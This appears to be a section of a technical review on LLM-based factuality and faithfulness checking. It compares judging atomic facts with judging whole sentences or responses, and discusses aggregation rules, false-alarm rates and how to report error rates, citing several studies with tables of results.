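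That study also saved calls by using atomic facts only where they were needed. In its benchmark, MuRGAT, models must support their answers by citing moments in a video. The judge must first separate statements that can be verified from the video, such as "The speaker points to the graph", from reasoning, such as "Therefore, option A is correct". Wan and colleagues tested five models with three prompts each on this step. The best balanced accuracy was 84.2% by sentence and 81.7% by atomic fact, and judging by sentence was more accurate in 14 of the 15 combinations. Since listing the facts first would also have taken many more calls, they used sentences for this step and split only the verifiable sentences with citations into atomic facts.

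### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

The extra calls would be worthwhile if they produced better verdicts. *MiniCheck* tested this in 2024 by giving GPT-4 and several specialized checkers the same claims, both whole and split into facts. A split claim passed only if every fact passed. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on the other checkers. Splitting also multiplied time and cost by two to four, because most claims contained two to four facts. *MiniCheck* recommends not splitting claims until doing so brings a clear gain in accuracy.

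Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, compared three ways of splitting with no splitting at all. The next table gives balanced accuracy for claims from Kamoi and colleagues' WICE dataset and for longer ChatGPT responses from a dataset called FELM:

| Texts and checker | No splitting | VeriScore's method | WICE's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
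| WICE, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting claims generally helps weak checkers and hurts strong ones. Simpler statements are easier for a weak checker to judge, but a strong checker could already handle the whole claim, so splitting only adds noise. The results in the table fit this only loosely, since VeriScore's method helped GPT-4o-mini, the strongest checker on FELM. The splitting method mattered at least as much as the checker's strength. FActScore's method, which produced the most facts, came last in three of the four rows.

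Hu and colleagues read cases that the checker had judged correctly before splitting but incorrectly after. They found splitting errors, such as lost context and changed meanings, and had a model look for these errors and revise the lists of facts. On FELM, with text split by FActScore's method, the revisions raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it reached without splitting. Most of the accuracy lost in that test therefore seems to have come from splitting errors rather than from the small size of the units.

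The way they combined the verdicts may have added to the problem, because a finer list of facts can change the result for a text even if every judgment stays the same. They took the harmonic mean of the facts' scores, which is n divided by the sum of 1/score over the n facts, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. Suppose one fact scores 0.1 and every other fact scores 0.9. With three facts, the harmonic mean is 0.25 and the text fails. With eleven, it is 0.52 and the text passes, although the checker still rejects the same fact.

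How much splitting a claim helps also depends on the evidence given to the checker. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on one dataset when each part of a claim came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, splitting brought almost no gain on that dataset and lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points on another. A faithfulness checker that attaches the full source to every fact is similar to the second setup, so it may gain less from splitting than one that finds the right passage for each fact.

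Splitting a claim can also distract a model that reasons at length. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues. Several attempts at the whole claim already covered the claim's different aspects.

In other cases, splitting exposes an error. Tran and colleagues describe a medical claim with a wrong detail, which a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter checker missed when judging the whole claim but caught when judging that detail alone. Under the two rules the paper describes, catching the detail changes the verdict if one refuted part is enough to refute the claim, but not if the majority label wins and the other parts have support.

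Leaving statements too large can also cause errors. Among their method's remaining errors, Magomere and colleagues repeatedly found statements with several parts that the method had not split, and that the checker accepted on evidence for only some of the parts. Human annotators make a similar mistake when they accept sentences that mix supported and unsupported facts.

### How mistakes accumulate

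Under the strict rule, each additional fact gives the judge another chance to reject a good text. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsupported facts and wrongly rejects 2% of supported ones, with independent mistakes:

| Facts in the text | Faithful texts rejected | Texts with one error rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 82% |
| 10 | 18% | 83% |
| 30 | 45% | 89% |

The judge is equally good in every row. It rejects more of the longer texts that contain an error, but only because it sometimes misses the real error and objects to something else. If half of all 30-fact texts contain one error, 66% of the rejected texts are unfaithful, compared with 18% if a tenth do. When splitting distorts facts, the share of false alarms rises further.

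The method in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* shows the same pattern. It flags a response if the evidence against any one claim outweighs the evidence for that claim. On a set of news summaries, it found 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. When the same entailment model judged each summary as a whole, it found only 52% of the unfaithful ones, but 83% of its flags were right. The two methods differed in how they divided the source, so splitting the summary may not account for the whole difference. On TofuEval, only 21% to 22% of the claim-by-claim method's flags were right.

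Small models may also be less accurate on isolated facts because they were trained on whole sentences. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) tested four entailment models on 9,824 short statements. Judging each statement's facts separately and combining the verdicts by rule was 0.6 to 0.8 points less accurate than judging the whole statement. However, 89% of the statements contained only one fact. If the entire loss came from the other 11%, accuracy on those fell by about six or seven points.

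Huang then trained models on single facts and combined their verdicts by adding the probabilities instead of applying the strict rule. Compared with training on whole sentences, this raised one model's accuracy on statements with three facts from 76.5% to 86.6%. Accuracy on statements with four facts fell from 88% to 72%, but there were only 25 of these.

A second check of the rejected facts can remove many false alarms and adds little work, since most facts in a good text pass the first time. BAFE and the two-model method in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* both work this way.

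### What a high correlation measures

The strongest numerical case for atomic facts among recent studies comes from Wan and colleagues. They compared several automated methods with human scores for 80 answers from four models. An answer's overall score was the share of its verifiable sentences that had a citation (coverage), multiplied by a measure of how well the citations supported the facts. The correlations with the human scores were:

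| Method | Overall score | Coverage | Whether citations fully support the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Separate ratings for each quality | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Separate ratings, sentence by sentence | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| The full method with atomic facts | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The rise from 0.35 to 0.86 overstates what smaller units contribute. The human scores were calculated from labels for atomic facts, using the same formula as the full method, so a judge that gave a single rating was compared against scores from a formula it did not use. The largest gain over sentence ratings is in coverage, which the full method measures by sentence. In the last column, which is closest to faithfulness, atomic facts raised the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.59. Human scores that did not depend on either unit, such as experts' decisions about whether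 they would rely on each answer, would provide fairer evidence.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows how a different kind of label can favour the opposite method. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer in a single call and labelled it supported, partially supported or unsupported. The prompts were similar in detail but followed four designs:

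- **Split the answer:** list the answer's claims and look for each one in the reference.
- **Holistic:** judge the answer as a whole, using a list of criteria that includes completeness.
- **Split the reference:** list the reference's claims and look for each one in the answer.
- **Split both:** do both checks.

There were 400 answers for each of three sets of questions. In every set, half of the answers were exact copies of the reference. For TruthfulQA, the other half were wrong answers, often common misconceptions. For ASQA and QAMPARI, they contained only half of the reference's answers, and the correct label was "partially supported". Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, used all four designs:

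| Design | TruthfulQA accuracy | ASQA accuracy | QAMPARI accuracy | Tokens per call, Opus 4.6 on ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 96–98% | 55–78% | 93–98% | 570 |
| Holistic | 93–97% | 70–85% | 99–100% | 493 |
| Split the reference | 96–99% | 87–98% | 99–100% | 631 |
| Split both | 97–98% | 76–90% | 98–99% | 852 |

On ASQA, splitting the answer into claims was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic design, and a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did worse with splitting. A list of the answer's claims omits whatever the answer leaves out, so the judge can confirm every claim and still miss an omission. In a smaller test, explicitly asking for completeness did not close the gap. Splitting the reference instead gives the judge a list of items to look for in the answer, so it can notice when one is missing.

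If an answer gives half of the reference correctly, it is incomplete, but the source supports everything it says. ASQA's labels count a judgment of "supported" as an error here, even though it is correct by the definition of faithfulness, so these errors don't show a weakness in checking faithfulness. TruthfulQA is the better test because its wrong answers contradict the reference. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer was 0.5 to 3.3 points more accurate than the holistic design and used slightly fewer tokens. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

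Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with nine of the original labels, all on ASQA. In one case, the answer gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage. The original label was "partially supported", and Zhang's was "supported". This change reversed the ranking:

| Judge | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference |
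|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 54 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 52 of 60 |

Each lead is only one or two answers, and a single person assigned the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. Still, the reversal is a good reason to decide whether omissions count as errors before choosing a judge.

The main test also provides little evidence about how often a judge rejects a good paraphrase, because all its supported answers are word-for-word copies of the reference. In long texts with many facts, these false alarms are the main drawback of splitting sentences into atomic facts.

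### Scoring a text by its worst sentence

An evaluator can stop at sentences and still avoid letting the good ones hide a bad one. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, measures how much more likely a language model finds a sentence when it can see the source. For a sentence of T tokens:

gap = (1/T) × sum over the tokens of [log p(token, with the source) − log p(token, without it)]

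A large gap suggests that the sentence depends on the source, and a small gap is a warning sign. Bouke scored each answer once by its average gap and once by its lowest sentence gap, then measured how well each score separated answers with an unsupported sentence from the rest:

| Benchmark | AUC with the average | AUC with the worst sentence |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.736 | 0.814 |
| TofuEval | 0.608 | 0.697 |
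| RAGBench | 0.604 | 0.643 |

The improvement was significant on the first two benchmarks but not on RAGBench, where the model could often produce a correct short answer from memory. On RAGTruth, it was significant with the 14-billion-parameter model in the table but not with the smaller ones.

Laban and colleagues found that averaging sentence scores worked better than taking the minimum, which is more sensitive to noise. That sensitivity may also explain why taking the minimum helped less with smaller models. However, the minimum matches Bouke's labels for whole answers, which follow the strict rule.

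The method's main attraction is that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it needs only about a forty-seventh of the computing that a 14-billion-parameter LLM judge uses per sentence. But its AUC for finding unsupported sentences in RAGTruth was 0.717, compared with 0.853 for the judge. MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task, scored 0.831 with about a twenty-eighth of the judge's computing. It offers the better trade-off between accuracy and computing if the texts resemble those it was trained on. On TofuEval, MiniCheck trailed the judge by more, scoring 0.788 to the judge's 0.881.

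### Wrong claims and wrong responses in system cards

Developers who use automated judges to measure their own models also have to choose whether to report errors by claim or by response, and the two rates can differ widely. In the GPT-5 system card, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. If errors were independent and all of them were major, responses averaging only 1.8 claims would produce these figures (1 − 0.873^1.8 ≈ 0.22). Real responses are surely longer, so many of the errors must be minor, or else they cluster in a few responses. If each response had eight claims and errors were independent, only about a quarter of the wrong claims would be major.

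The two rates can therefore move separately. The next table starts with an invented model that makes ten claims per response, 10% of them wrong, with a quarter of the errors major. Each later row changes one thing:

| Change to the model | Claims per response | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | 22% |
| Twice as many claims of the same quality | 20 | 10% | 40% |
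| Ten trivial claims added, all correct | 20 | 5% | 22% |
| Half of the minor errors removed | 10 | 6% | 22% |
| The same errors confined to a fifth of responses | 10 | 10% | 15% |

In the third row, the claim rate halves although readers see as many errors as before, so a developer could improve it by making a model wordier. The response rate nearly doubles in the second row although the model is no less accurate per claim, so using that rate would penalize fuller answers.

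In practice, longer answers can also be less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If the short biographies had 15 claims and the long ones 75, and errors were independent, the share of biographies with any error would rise from 57% to almost 100%. Scoring whole responses would therefore make a four-point drop in the accuracy of claims look much larger. Readers can interpret a response-level score only if the developer also publishes the average number of claims per response and the share of errors that are major.
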